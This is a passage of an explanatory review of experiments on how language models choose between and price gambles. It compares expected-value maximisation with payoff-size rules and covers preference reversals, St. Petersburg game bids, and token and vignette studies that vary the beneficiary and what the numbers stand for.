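A chooser who gives the 50% chance a weight of w compares wG with S. If the coefficients are scaled so that β₁ + β₂ = 1, this chooser has β₂ = 2w − 1. A weight of 0.6 gives β₂ = 0.2, even though the chooser never looks for the largest number. An experiment must vary the gambles' probabilities to show whether a positive β₂ reflects the size of the payoff or a distorted view of the odds.

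### How models rate the same amounts

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how they would feel about winning or losing each amount, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The answers are ratings in text, and the researchers make no claim that models feel anything. They summarised the ratings with the formula

rating = β × amount^ρ

with separate values of β and ρ for wins and losses. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly matters.

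When models rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37 for all nine models. On gpt-5-nano's fitted curve for wins, £1 has a rating of about 27 and £10 has a rating of about 39, so ten times the money raises the rating by less than half. Eight of the nine models also rated a £1 win more strongly than a £1 loss. People usually show no such difference in this task, and they tend to give losses more weight when making choices.

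The ratings became almost linear when gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, the only models tested this way, rated all the amounts in one prompt. The exponent ρ rose to 0.98 for gpt-5-nano, and for kimi-k2.5 it rose to 0.96 for wins and 0.87 for losses. When the two models rated one amount at a time but could see their earlier answers, the exponents were between these values and the original ones.

In 25 of the 30 runs, gpt-5-nano returned each amount, rounded to a whole number, as its rating. For example, it rated winning £12 as +12 and losing £12 as −12. The signs show that the model distinguished wins from losses, but the ratings otherwise repeat the numbers in the prompt, so their linearity may not be evidence that the model values each pound equally. Writing the amounts in pence would be a useful test, because £12 would become 1,200, which is outside the rating scale.

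If gpt-5-nano had chosen by the isolated ratings, its choices would have been very different. On its fitted curve for wins, about 16 pence gets half the rating of £12. A chooser who maximised the average rating would therefore prefer any sure win above about 16 pence to an even chance of £12. The smallest sure amount was 20 pence, so this chooser would never gamble for a win, whereas gpt-5-nano almost always did when the EV favoured it.

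The researchers found a similar result with a more flexible test, in which they built choice models from each run's ratings and let the weights on gains, losses and sure amounts vary freely. For the two AI models tested in every condition, the ratings-based choice models clearly outperformed a shared money-based model only once, when kimi-k2.5 could see its earlier answers in the pound gambles. A money-based model fitted to each run separately did better still.

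This means that an isolated rating is a poor guide to whether a model will gamble. It doesn't prove that models have separate values for ratings and choices, because the ratings also became more linear when the model could compare outcomes, and a choice always presents at least two.

### Three problems with unequal odds

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of options with different probabilities. The pairs resemble well-known problems from research on people but use new numbers to make memorised answers less likely. The table also shows which options several hypothetical choosers would pick when the payoffs are gains.

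| Option A | Option B | EVs | EV | Size rule | Higher probability | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | A | A | B | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | A | B | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 | B | A | B | B |

Only the last pair separates EV from the size rule, but the first two separate EV from always taking the more likely prize. A model that consistently answers A, A, B doesn't follow any of the other three rules in the table, or the priority heuristic, which predicts A, B, B.

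Ge and colleagues also presented each pair as losses, swapped the order of the options and asked for different kinds of explanation. They put each question to a model ten times and correlated its choices with those that maximise EV. A model that always took the larger gain and avoided the larger loss would agree with EV on four of the six basic questions, which gives a correlation of only 0.33.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which their developers train to work through problems, mostly followed EV. For GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 1, higher than the size rule would produce. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14, which Ge and colleagues attribute to having used problems where people are known to depart from EV.

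The conversational models' answers changed a lot when the options swapped places. The size rule predicts no change, so it doesn't fully explain their choices, though a correlation below 0.5 might suggest that they followed it. They may have responded partly to payoff size and partly to position, or had no stable rule at all. Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model's choices and people's was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

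Some of the open models come in both reasoning and conversational versions, and comparing the two helps to narrow down the cause. The reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B all followed EV more closely than the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference. Olmo complicates this conclusion because its conversational version was built from an early version of the reasoning model. Such training is evidently not enough if later training changes how the model answers.

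Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. The prompts asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. The researchers didn't separately test prompts that required the choice first and prompts that required the explanation first.

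### How much three problems can show

Three problems are enough to detect effects of order, framing and explanation, since those comparisons use the same gambles throughout, and to reject a simple rule for a model that consistently gives the EV answers. But repeating a question ten times gives only a better estimate of the model's answer to that question, and little evidence of how it would choose with other payoffs or probabilities.

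The three problems put few constraints on the fitted utility functions. Ge and colleagues value a payoff of x at x^σ and distort probabilities with the formula from the first section. For GPT-5.1, their main fit gives σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, which means mildly diminishing marginal value and too much weight on small chances. Another version of the theory gives σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16, which means increasing marginal value and too little weight on small chances. Both fits predict the choices A, A, B, as does plain EV. The 95% interval they report for the 0.87 estimate is 1.28 to 1.35, which does not contain the estimate.

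Such a fit can also match choices that follow payoff size without making that rule apparent. As the exponent σ grows, the larger payoff counts for more, until differences in probability no longer matter. In one condition, the fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had σ = 48, which makes a loss of 100 count about seven times as much as a loss of 96. For losses, the fit predicts that the model will tend to avoid the largest number, but not consistently. With the odds of the second pair, it would avoid the possible loss of 5,000 about 83% of the time. For gains, the same fit predicts nearly random choices.

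That condition replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The conversational models' choices agreed with EV much less under this condition, while the leading reasoning models changed only moderately. Part of the difficulty comes from sampling noise. In the first pair the true EVs differ by 0.36, but with 20 payoffs in each list, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 15. Either list is almost equally likely to have the higher average, so a model can average the payoffs correctly and still pick the option with the lower true EV.

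A regression with both EV and largest payoff wouldn't help separate their effects in these data. The second pair has much larger amounts than the other two, so in the gain versions the differences in EV and in largest payoff are almost perfectly correlated.

### Betting on known odds

The Cambridge Gambling Task varies the odds more systematically. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. The player guesses that box's colour and decides how much to stake on the guess. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an adapted version to five models and 120 people, with colour splits from 6:4 to 9:1.

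All five models chose the more common colour nearly every time, while people often didn't, especially when the split was close to even. This is good evidence that the models' choices reflected the odds. It is weaker evidence that they followed expected value, because the colour with the larger printed number of boxes is always the better guess.

The stakes are more informative. If a right guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, as in the standard task, then staking b on a colour with probability p has an EV of

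p × b − (1 − p) × b = (2p − 1) × b

This is positive whenever p is above 50%, so a risk-neutral player stakes as much as possible even at 6:4. A player whose utility is the logarithm of total holdings would instead stake a fraction 2p − 1 of those holdings, which is 20% at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1.

The two newest models in the experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, staked around 90% at every split. People staked about 25% when the odds were weak and raised their stakes as the odds improved. Of the other three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than half and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically under 30%.

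Maximising EV would produce the constant high stakes of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but so would a habit of choosing the largest available stake or a strong taste for risk. An experimenter could separate EV from payoff size by making the rarer colour pay more. Suppose there are seven red boxes and three blue ones, and a correct guess of blue wins three times the stake. Blue then has the larger payoff but an EV of only 0.2 per unit staked, compared with 0.4 for red. If blue wins five times the stake, its EV rises to 0.8, so it has both the larger payoff and the higher EV.

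Li and colleagues also ran the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the choices with larger rewards did have lower EV. Players draw cards from four decks and learn from the results. Two of the decks pay more per card but earn less in the long run because of occasional penalties. All five models learned to favour the other two decks and scored better than people. A model that went by the larger regular reward would have favoured the higher-paying decks. But those decks must also have heavier penalties, since they earn less overall, so a model that just avoided big losses would also have chosen the other two.

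### Earlier experiments

Results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley et al., 2025) reviews several of them. GPT-3 showed some common human biases, including preferring certain outcomes and giving too much weight to rare ones. Later work found that these biases had largely disappeared in models after GPT-3.5.

Another early experiment used choices13k, a large collection of people's choices between gambles. Binz and Schulz gave descriptions of the gambles to LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models, and recorded the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. They then trained a separate statistical model to predict people's choices from those numbers. This method can show that LLaMA's internal representations contain information relevant to human choice, but not what LLaMA would choose, because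 LLaMA made no choices in the experiment.

Ross and colleagues used price lists, which are closer to the ladders in the first section. They showed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o a gamble with seven sure amounts and asked which amounts they would accept instead of the gamble. A second list then narrowed the range between the accepted and rejected amounts. In principle, this can distinguish a model that follows EV from one that follows the size rule, because the second would reject every sure amount below the gamble's top prize.

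Hartley and colleagues found three problems with the method. GPT-4o often misjudged the size of the amounts when a gamble had a negative EV. The sure amounts were also spaced by equal ratios, which makes the steps between large amounts very wide. For example, if a gamble pays between $10 and $1,000, the two highest of seven such amounts are $464 and $1,000. Finally, when the researchers told the model to adopt a personality, it often accepted every sure amount or rejected them all. Rejecting them all matches the size rule, but the model did this only when given a personality, and it sometimes accepted them all instead, so unstable responses are the more likely explanation.

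## Experiments that ask for a price instead of a choice

An experimenter can use a ladder to work out a gamble's certainty equivalent from a series of choices, or ask for it directly as the lowest price at which the chooser would sell the gamble. Expected utility theory predicts that both methods rank gambles in the same order, because a gamble that someone prefers must be worth more money to them. A model that maximises EV would price every gamble at its EV and choose the one with the higher price. A model that follows the size rule would choose the gamble with the larger prize and also ask more for it. Unless two gambles are tied, neither model's choices would contradict its prices.

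### Preference reversals in people

People often contradict themselves in this way. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of gambles with similar EVs, each made up of a likely bet and a long shot. In one pair, the likely bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (EV $3.95), and the long shot was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (EV $3.94). The students chose a gamble from each pair and, about an hour later, named a selling price for each gamble separately.

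The students chose the likely bet about half the time. But 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. This pattern is called a preference reversal. The opposite, choosing the long shot but asking more for the likely bet, was rare, and 144 students never did it. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the likely bets close to theirs.

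In another of their experiments, 66 students gave buying prices for the bets in 49 pairs. Reversals were less common. More students priced the long shot above the likely bet when its prize was larger relative to the likely bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03).

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players bet their own money. After a player named a price for a gamble, a roulette wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the gamble for the amount offered. Otherwise, the player had to play it. This procedure rewards honest pricing, because an inflated price can only prevent a sale the player would have wanted. Players still priced the long shot higher in 81% of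 the cases where they had chosen the likely bet, but priced the likely bet higher in only 10% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot.

The casino game also included gambles with negative EVs, which players could pay to avoid. These gambles produced the opposite pattern. When players chose the long shot, they usually then priced it as the worse of the two, apparently because its large possible loss dominated the price. This counts against the idea that people overprice long shots out of a bargaining habit or a wish to keep playing, because either motive would also have made the long shots with negative EVs look better.

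Such contradictions can cost money. Suppose someone values a long shot at $6 and a likely bet at $4 but prefers the likely bet. A trader can sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the likely bet, and then buy that back for $4, which leaves them $2 poorer and with neither bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences while playing for real money. Six changed some answers after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about this kind of trade, but two insisted that their answers were right.

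### Scale compatibility and its rivals

The best-known explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to information that is on the same scale as the answer. A price and a gamble's payoffs are both amounts of money, whereas a probability has to be translated into money before it can affect the price. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded that reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots, and that scale compatibility explains this overpricing.

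Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that someone pricing an attractive gamble starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, but not far enough. A likely bet needs little adjustment, so the overpricing mostly affects long shots. One student defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

Eye movements fit this account. In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel, 2021), 30 people named selling prices for 120 gambles and 29 others ranked the same gambles in sets of six. Those who named prices looked more at the payoffs, relative to the probabilities, than those who ranked. With ranking, the usual preference reversal also became less common than the opposite one.

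Shubatt and Yang instead propose that people find it hard to compare a long shot with sure amounts, and that this uncertainty pulls the price they give it towards the middle of the available range. When their subjects valued gambles in probabilities instead of money, the overall imbalance between choices and valuations disappeared. Scale compatibility also predicts a change in this direction, because the gamble's probabilities are then on the same scale as the answer. The result therefore doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

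Reversals could also come from random errors. Suppose a share t of people truly prefer the likely bet, and errors flip a choice with probability r and the order of two prices with probability s. The usual reversal is then more common than the opposite one by

(2t − 1) × (s − r)

This difference is zero if people are evenly divided or if both tasks are equally error-prone. But if 80% truly prefer the likely bet, and errors flip 10% of choices and 30% of price comparisons, the usual reversal is 12 percentage points more common than the opposite one, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this model and rejected it. Fitting their first experiment, where the gap was 39 points, would require t × (1 − t) to be about 0.29, but it cannot exceed 0.25.

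Their test assumed that everyone makes errors at the same rate. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) let people differ in both their preferences and their errors, which makes stable preferences much harder to rule out. Even under their strictest assumptions, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments. With more detailed data, which included choices and valuations from the same people, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. But choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half of these groups, so this pattern may be less universal than the early experiments suggested.

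### Measuring reversals in language models

A preregistered experiment from May 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same contradiction. It used 28 pairs of a likely bet and a long shot, some with nearly equal EVs and some in which one gamble had a modestly higher EV, plus eight dominance checks. Separate prompts asked which gamble the model preferred, its selling price for the likely bet and its selling price for the long shot. The experiment used three prompt formats, the lowest and highest reasoning settings for each model, and ten repeats, which gives

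36 pairs × 3 questions × 3 formats × 2 settings × 4 models × 10 repeats = 25,920 calls

The models had no memory between calls, so no model could knowingly contradict an earlier answer. The experiment instead estimated how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with randomly drawn prices. If p is the share of choices that go to the likely bet, and q is the probability that the likely bet gets the higher price, with ties split evenly, then

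inconsistency = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.35, the first term (the usual reversal) is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 and the second (the opposite reversal) is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, for a total of 0.59.

Some of this disagreement may come from pairing unrelated answers at random, so the experiment also reported a lower bound on it, the difference between p and q. If 80% of choices favour the likely bet but only 35% of price comparisons do, at least 45% of pairs disagree however the answers are matched up.

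The total inconsistency is hard to interpret on its own. An EV maximiser that is indifferent between two gambles chooses each half the time and gives them equal prices, so p and q are both 0.5. Its total inconsistency is therefore 0.5, even though it has made no mistake. The imbalance between the two kinds of reversal is more informative because it equals p − q, which is zero for this model.

| Chooser | p | q | Inconsistency | Usual reversal | Opposite reversal | Lower bound |
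|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent EV maximiser, chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Indifferent EV maximiser, always takes the likely bet | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Size rule for both choices and prices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses the higher probability, prices by the larger prize | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

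The second row shows that an imbalance can arise even when a model's choices never contradict its prices. A model that prices two gambles equally and breaks every tie by choosing the likely bet gets a lower bound of 0.5. This habit is plausible because most of the models Marks and Vollberg tested preferred the sure amount at ties.

O'Donoghue and colleagues provide a stricter test. If a single chooser has stable preferences and its errors don't favour either side, p and q can differ, but both must be above 0.5 or both below it. The example with 0.8 and 0.35 fails this test, but the habit of breaking ties does not, because it puts q at exactly 0.5.

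### What the four models did

The table gives the averages across the four models for the main prompt format, which stated probabilities as decimals.

| Measure | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the likely bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
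| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The usual reversal was more than four times as common as the opposite one at both settings. The usual rate minus the opposite rate equals the average of p − q, which was 29.4 points at the lowest setting and 20.1 at the highest. The lower bound is the average absolute value of p − q. Combining the two averages shows that, at the lowest setting, about 32 of the 34 points in the lower bound came from cases where the model favoured the likely bet more in its choices than in its prices.

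More reasoning mainly made the answers more uniform. Total inconsistency fell by 17.7 points, but the lower bound fell by only 7.1. At the highest reasoning setting, random matching accounted for less than 4 of the remaining 31 points. Inconsistency fell for every model, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5. Visible answers were also about ten times as long on average at the highest settings, which may have contributed to the drop, but Gemini became more consistent even though its visible answers got slightly shorter.

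The models were rarely inconsistent on the dominance checks, so the gap isn't due to an inability to compare gambles. Breaking ties in favour of the likely bet probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. The analysis counted two bets as tied if their prices were within 25 cents of each other. Each tied pair adds at most 50 points to its own lower bound, so more than half of the pairs would have to be tied for ties alone to produce 27 points. Applying the test of O'Donoghue and colleagues to each pair and model separately would show how much of the gap stable preferences can't explain. The paper is a work in progress, so the figures may change.

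The result counts against the size rule as an account of the models' choices. The rule predicts that the models would never choose the likely bet, but they must have chosen it at least 38.9% of the time at the lowest setting, since every usual reversal begins with that choice. Every usual reversal also involves pricing the long shot at least as high as the likely bet, so the models must have done that at least 38.9% of the time too. The influence of a large payoff seems to depend on whether the prompt asks for a choice or a price. Marks and Vollberg's rating task showed a similar gap between isolated judgements and choices.

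Scale compatibility would explain this, but so might something like the theory of Shubatt and Yang. The prompts had no price list, but an uncertain model could shift its price towards the midpoint between zero and the prize. The price would then be too high for a 25% chance of $32, where the midpoint is $16, and too low for an 80% chance of $10, where the midpoint is $5, because both bets have an EV of $8. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

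Asking for prices on many gambles with the same EV would measure the influence of payoff size more directly. If that EV were $8, a model that prices by EV would price each gamble at about $8, whatever the prize. If the model's prices rose with the prize, the experimenter could ask for the answer in cents, or as a probability of winning a fixed amount, to see whether the influence of payoff size depends on the answer's scale.

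### Bids for a game with infinite expected value

The St. Petersburg game is an old puzzle in which EV gives advice that almost nobody follows. The player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Its EV is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which is infinite, so an EV maximiser would pay any price to play. People usually offer only a few dollars, and the declining utility of extra money is one explanation. A chooser whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth would pay about $11 with savings of $1,000, and about $21 with savings of $1 million.

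In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. They ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable, and 30 times at 0.7, which allows more variation. They used each model's median answer as its bid. At temperature 0, 25 models gave a finite bid, and at 0.7, 26 did. The median bid was $20 at temperature 0 and $10 at 0.7.

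The models may have simply copied these cautious-looking bids from the prompt, which told them to answer with a number and gave "10, 20, 100" as examples. Both medians were among those examples. The bids might also reflect the declining value of money or a sense of what a reasonable person would say. They don't follow EV, and asking for EV first made little difference, since 23 of the 28 models gave a finite bid and the medians were again $10 and $20.

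### Capping the number of tosses

The most revealing variant stops the game after 20 tosses. If none of them lands heads, the player wins $2²⁰, or $1,048,576, the same prize as for heads on the 20th toss. Each of the 20 possible winning tosses still adds $1 to the EV. The chance of 20 tails in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, so that outcome adds another $1:

20 × $1 + (1/2²⁰) × $2²⁰ = $21

Nearly all the models bid exactly this amount. At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 fell into the category that Huang and colleagues define by a bid of $21, and at 0.7, 26 did. (The category also includes infinite and impossible bids, but they report that most models gave the EV.)

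This is good evidence that the bids followed EV instead of a number in the prompt. The prompt includes the cap of 20 tosses and the prize of $2²⁰, but not the number 21. A model that copied the cap would have bid $20, as would one that forgot the prize for 20 tails. The bids also show no aversion to risk, since a player who pays $21 loses money 15 times out of 16. However, the bids can't distinguish number-only EV from choice by stated value, because every amount is in dollars.

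Nobody who wants more money should bid less for the original game than for the capped one, because the original pays at least as much for any sequence of tosses and pays more after 20 tails in a row. But at temperature 0.7, the median bid for the original game was $10, while all but two models fell into the $21 category for the capped one. At least 11 models must therefore have bid $10 or less for the original game and fallen into the $21 category for the capped one.

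One explanation is that the models use the EV when it is a usable number and give a conventional answer when it is infinite. Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" to the capped game left 26 of the 28 bids unchanged at temperature 0. When the prompt also had a separate line for the EV, the same words lowered 16 of the 28 bids. So some models may treat a request for a price as a request for the EV unless the prompt has a separate place to state it.

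The sample favours this result, because Huang and colleagues excluded models that couldn't work out the EV of the original game, which were open models such as Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B. The finding therefore applies to models that can do this arithmetic and provides little evidence about other models.

### Repeated play and stated endowments

In another variant, the player has $10,000 and can play the original game 100 times at the same price each time, so the player can afford at most $100 a game. Of the 28 models, 15 bid the full $100 at temperature 0, and 13 did at temperature 0.7. An EV maximiser would bid $100, because the game's EV is infinite and only the budget limits the price. But the prompt contains the number 100 twice, as the number of games and as an example answer, so a model that copied the number would also bid $100.

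A similar problem arises when the prompt states how much money the player has. Huang and colleagues gave the player either $100 or $10,000. A chooser with logarithmic utility would bid about $8 with $100 and about $14 with $10,000. Only five of the 28 models raised their bids moderately, which the researchers considered human-like. Ten responded weakly or not at all. The remaining 13 went to an extreme, such as bidding everything they had. Both an EV maximiser and a model that copied the stated endowment would bid everything.

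Telling the models the player's job made even less difference. The jobs were a sorter of farm products, a nurse and a computer systems manager, with average annual pay in Washington State ranging from about $37,000 to $235,000. The prompts gave the job and the place but not the pay. At temperature 0, only four models bid more with each step up in pay.

The repeated game would be more informative with different numbers, such as $9,300 and 60 games. The player could then afford $155 a game. That figure would not appear in the prompt, so a model that bids up to its budget would have to calculate it.

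## Experiments that change what the numbers stand for

Most of the experiments so far used the same unit for every amount in a choice, so they couldn't distinguish number-only expected value (EV) from choice by stated value. Other experiments keep the numerals the same but change what they stand for or who receives the amounts.

Under number-only EV, changing what the numbers stand for should not change a model's answers. If the answers do change, the model isn't choosing by the numerals alone. Unchanged answers are harder to interpret, because a risk-neutral chooser who goes by stated value also has no reason to switch unless the good's worth isn't proportional to its amount, as with doses of medicine beyond what a patient needs.

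### Tokens for the model, another AI or a person

Mikaelson and colleagues ran their token ladder with the model choosing for itself, for another AI system or for a person. In the last two cases, the model had to estimate what the beneficiary would prefer. As before, the gamble's EV was 10 tokens, the tokens had no stated use, and a certainty equivalent of 9.5 counted as risk-neutral. The table gives certainty equivalents for seven of the nine models.

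| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models chose differently depending on who benefited, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, valued a gamble for a person at 22% below its expected value, and Claude Opus 5 valued it at 20% below.

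Arithmetic on the numerals can't explain these differences, because the numerals were identical in all three versions. The differences may reflect an assumption that people are risk-averse, as most are in experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's constant 9.50 is harder to interpret, because the question was about the person's preferences but the prompt didn't describe them. The model's answer may not have taken the person into account, or the model may have had no basis for predicting that this person would be cautious about useless tokens.

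### Tokens that determine something else

In a second phase, the prompt also explained what the final number of tokens would determine. For an AI beneficiary, more tokens meant either more extra GPU cores for future tasks or stronger steering of its future responses towards helpful behaviour, but the prompt didn't specify how much each token added. For a person, each token was worth $10.

Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, while GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent didn't change. Of the 42 comparisons with usable answers, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. Only two of the shifts exceeded one token, and both came from Opus 5 when the tokens determined steering.

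Adding a consequence also makes the prompt longer, so comparing cores with steering is cleaner than comparing either with plain tokens. When choosing for itself, Opus 5 switched to the sure amount 0.55 tokens earlier with steering than with cores, and Kimi K3 switched 0.43 tokens earlier. Mikaelson and colleagues found six reliable differences between cores and steering across four models, all in this direction. Those models were evidently responding to more than the numerals. It is unclear whether their extra caution made sense, because the prompts didn't specify how much each additional core or amount of steering would help.

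The $10 rate is the only exact conversion in the experiment, and it applies to both options. It therefore gives a risk-neutral chooser no reason to switch at a different point, though it could make someone with diminishing utility for money more cautious. Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious by 0.67 tokens, and Kimi K3 became less cautious by 0.39 tokens. Opus 5, which was already cautious when choosing on a person's behalf, showed no reliable change.

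Mikaelson and colleagues also conclude that the effects of beneficiary and money add up without interacting, but their experiment can't test this. For Gemini, choosing for a person lowers the certainty equivalent by 0.39 tokens and adding money lowers it by another 0.67, for a total of 1.06. The two steps would add up to the total even if the effects interacted, because the second step starts where the first one ends. A test for interaction would also need a version in which the model's own tokens were worth money, which the experiment didn't include.

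### Thirteen realistic decisions

The study's most realistic prompts are thirteen vignettes, or short descriptions of a decision. Seven are about an AI system's own situation and six are about people. In each, the model chooses between a sure outcome and an option with two equally likely outcomes, and the researchers vary the sure outcome as they do on the token ladder.

| What the numbers measure | Gamble's outcomes | Average |
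|---|---|---|
| AI's processing speed, in teraflops | 200 or 30 | 115 |
| AI's user satisfaction score | 88 or 45 | 66.5 |
| AI's daily energy, in megawatt-hours | 150 or 40 | 95 |
| AI's accuracy with a new dataset | 95% or 60% | 77.5% |
| Tasks the AI completes with new tools | 92% or 50% | 71% |
| Decisions per 100 that the AI makes without human review | 80 or 10 | 45 |
| AI's monthly users, in millions | 50 or 2 | 26 |
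| Years of life after a diagnosis | 15 or 2 | 8.5 |
| Pension fund's annual return | 12% or 2% | 7% |
| Grain harvest, in tonnes per hectare | 7 or 1 | 4 |
| Years to finish a subway extension | 3 or 12 | 7.5 |
| Average school test score | 82 or 58 | 70 |
| Biodiversity index | 85 or 35 | 60 |

Most models were close to risk-neutral on most of the vignettes. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse on six of the thirteen, with risk premiums below −20%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only on the pension fund vignette.

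The subway vignette is a useful check because a smaller number is better. A model that always favored more years would take a certain 12-year wait over an even chance of 3 or 12 years. The study discards a model's answers to a scenario if the model makes this kind of mistake. Only 6 of the 147 sets of answers from one group of seven newer models failed any of the study's checks, so most of these models probably read the subway vignette correctly. Even a model that otherwise computes number-only EV must therefore be processing enough of the prompt to determine whether more is better.

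In the medical vignette, the treatment gives half of the patients 15 years on average and the other half 2 years, so the average across all patients is a predictable 8.5 and the policymaker isn't really gambling. A policymaker who wants to maximise total years of life should compare that average with the sure option. One who avoids the treatment despite its higher average may be objecting to the inequality between patients rather than the risk.

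### Measuring the effect of context

A model that is cautious in a vignette may be just as cautious about a plain gamble with the same numbers. To separate the two, Mikaelson and colleagues first express the certainty equivalent (CE) as a position between the gamble's worst outcome L and best outcome H:

u = (CE − L) / (H − L)

A value of 0.5 means risk neutrality. They then subtract a number-only baseline, which predicts the model's u for a gamble with the same average and spread, using its answers to dollar gambles with no story. The difference is the residual:

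residual = u − baseline

A residual of zero means the story made no difference, and a negative residual means it made the model more cautious. In the vignette about AI autonomy, Opus 5 had a residual of −0.44. The gamble's two outcomes are 70 decisions apart, so this residual lowers the model's switching point by about 31 decisions per 100. The switching point falls from a baseline of roughly 40 to about 10, near the gamble's worst outcome.

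The baseline uses dollars, while the vignettes use years, tonnes and other units. To check whether the word "dollars" matters, the researchers repeated some of the plain gambles with the same numbers in tokens. Six of the eight models with a usable baseline showed no detectable difference. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were closer to risk-neutral with tokens than with dollars, which is evidence against number-only EV for those two models.

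The study also compares older and newer models from seven families, using the thirteen vignettes and the eight token versions. It counts a scenario as shifting a model if the residual differs from zero by more than half a step of the ladder, after allowing for statistical error. By this measure, the scenarios shifted older models in 65 of 131 usable cases and newer ones in 43 of 141.

The number of shifts fell overall but rose in some model families. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 together had 39 shifts. Their successors had only three, all on the pension vignette, where GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro became more cautious. The Llama, Kimi and GLM models together went from 26 shifts in the older versions to 40 in the newer ones.

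More shifts in a model's choices don't necessarily mean that it is more sensitive to what the numbers stand for. Llama 4 Maverick is cautious about plain dollar gambles, and adding a story makes it almost risk-neutral in nearly every scenario. The residuals therefore show a large effect of context, even though the story moves the model's choices closer to expected value. In the token scenarios, some of the effect also comes from the difference between dollars and tokens.

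Opus 5, which isn't part of the comparison between generations, follows a different pattern. Nine of the thirteen vignettes made it more cautious and none made it bolder. The largest shifts came from vignettes about an AI's autonomy, number of users, energy and processing speed. But its results in all eight token scenarios were within 0.04 of its baseline, which seems to contradict its clear response to beneficiaries and steering.

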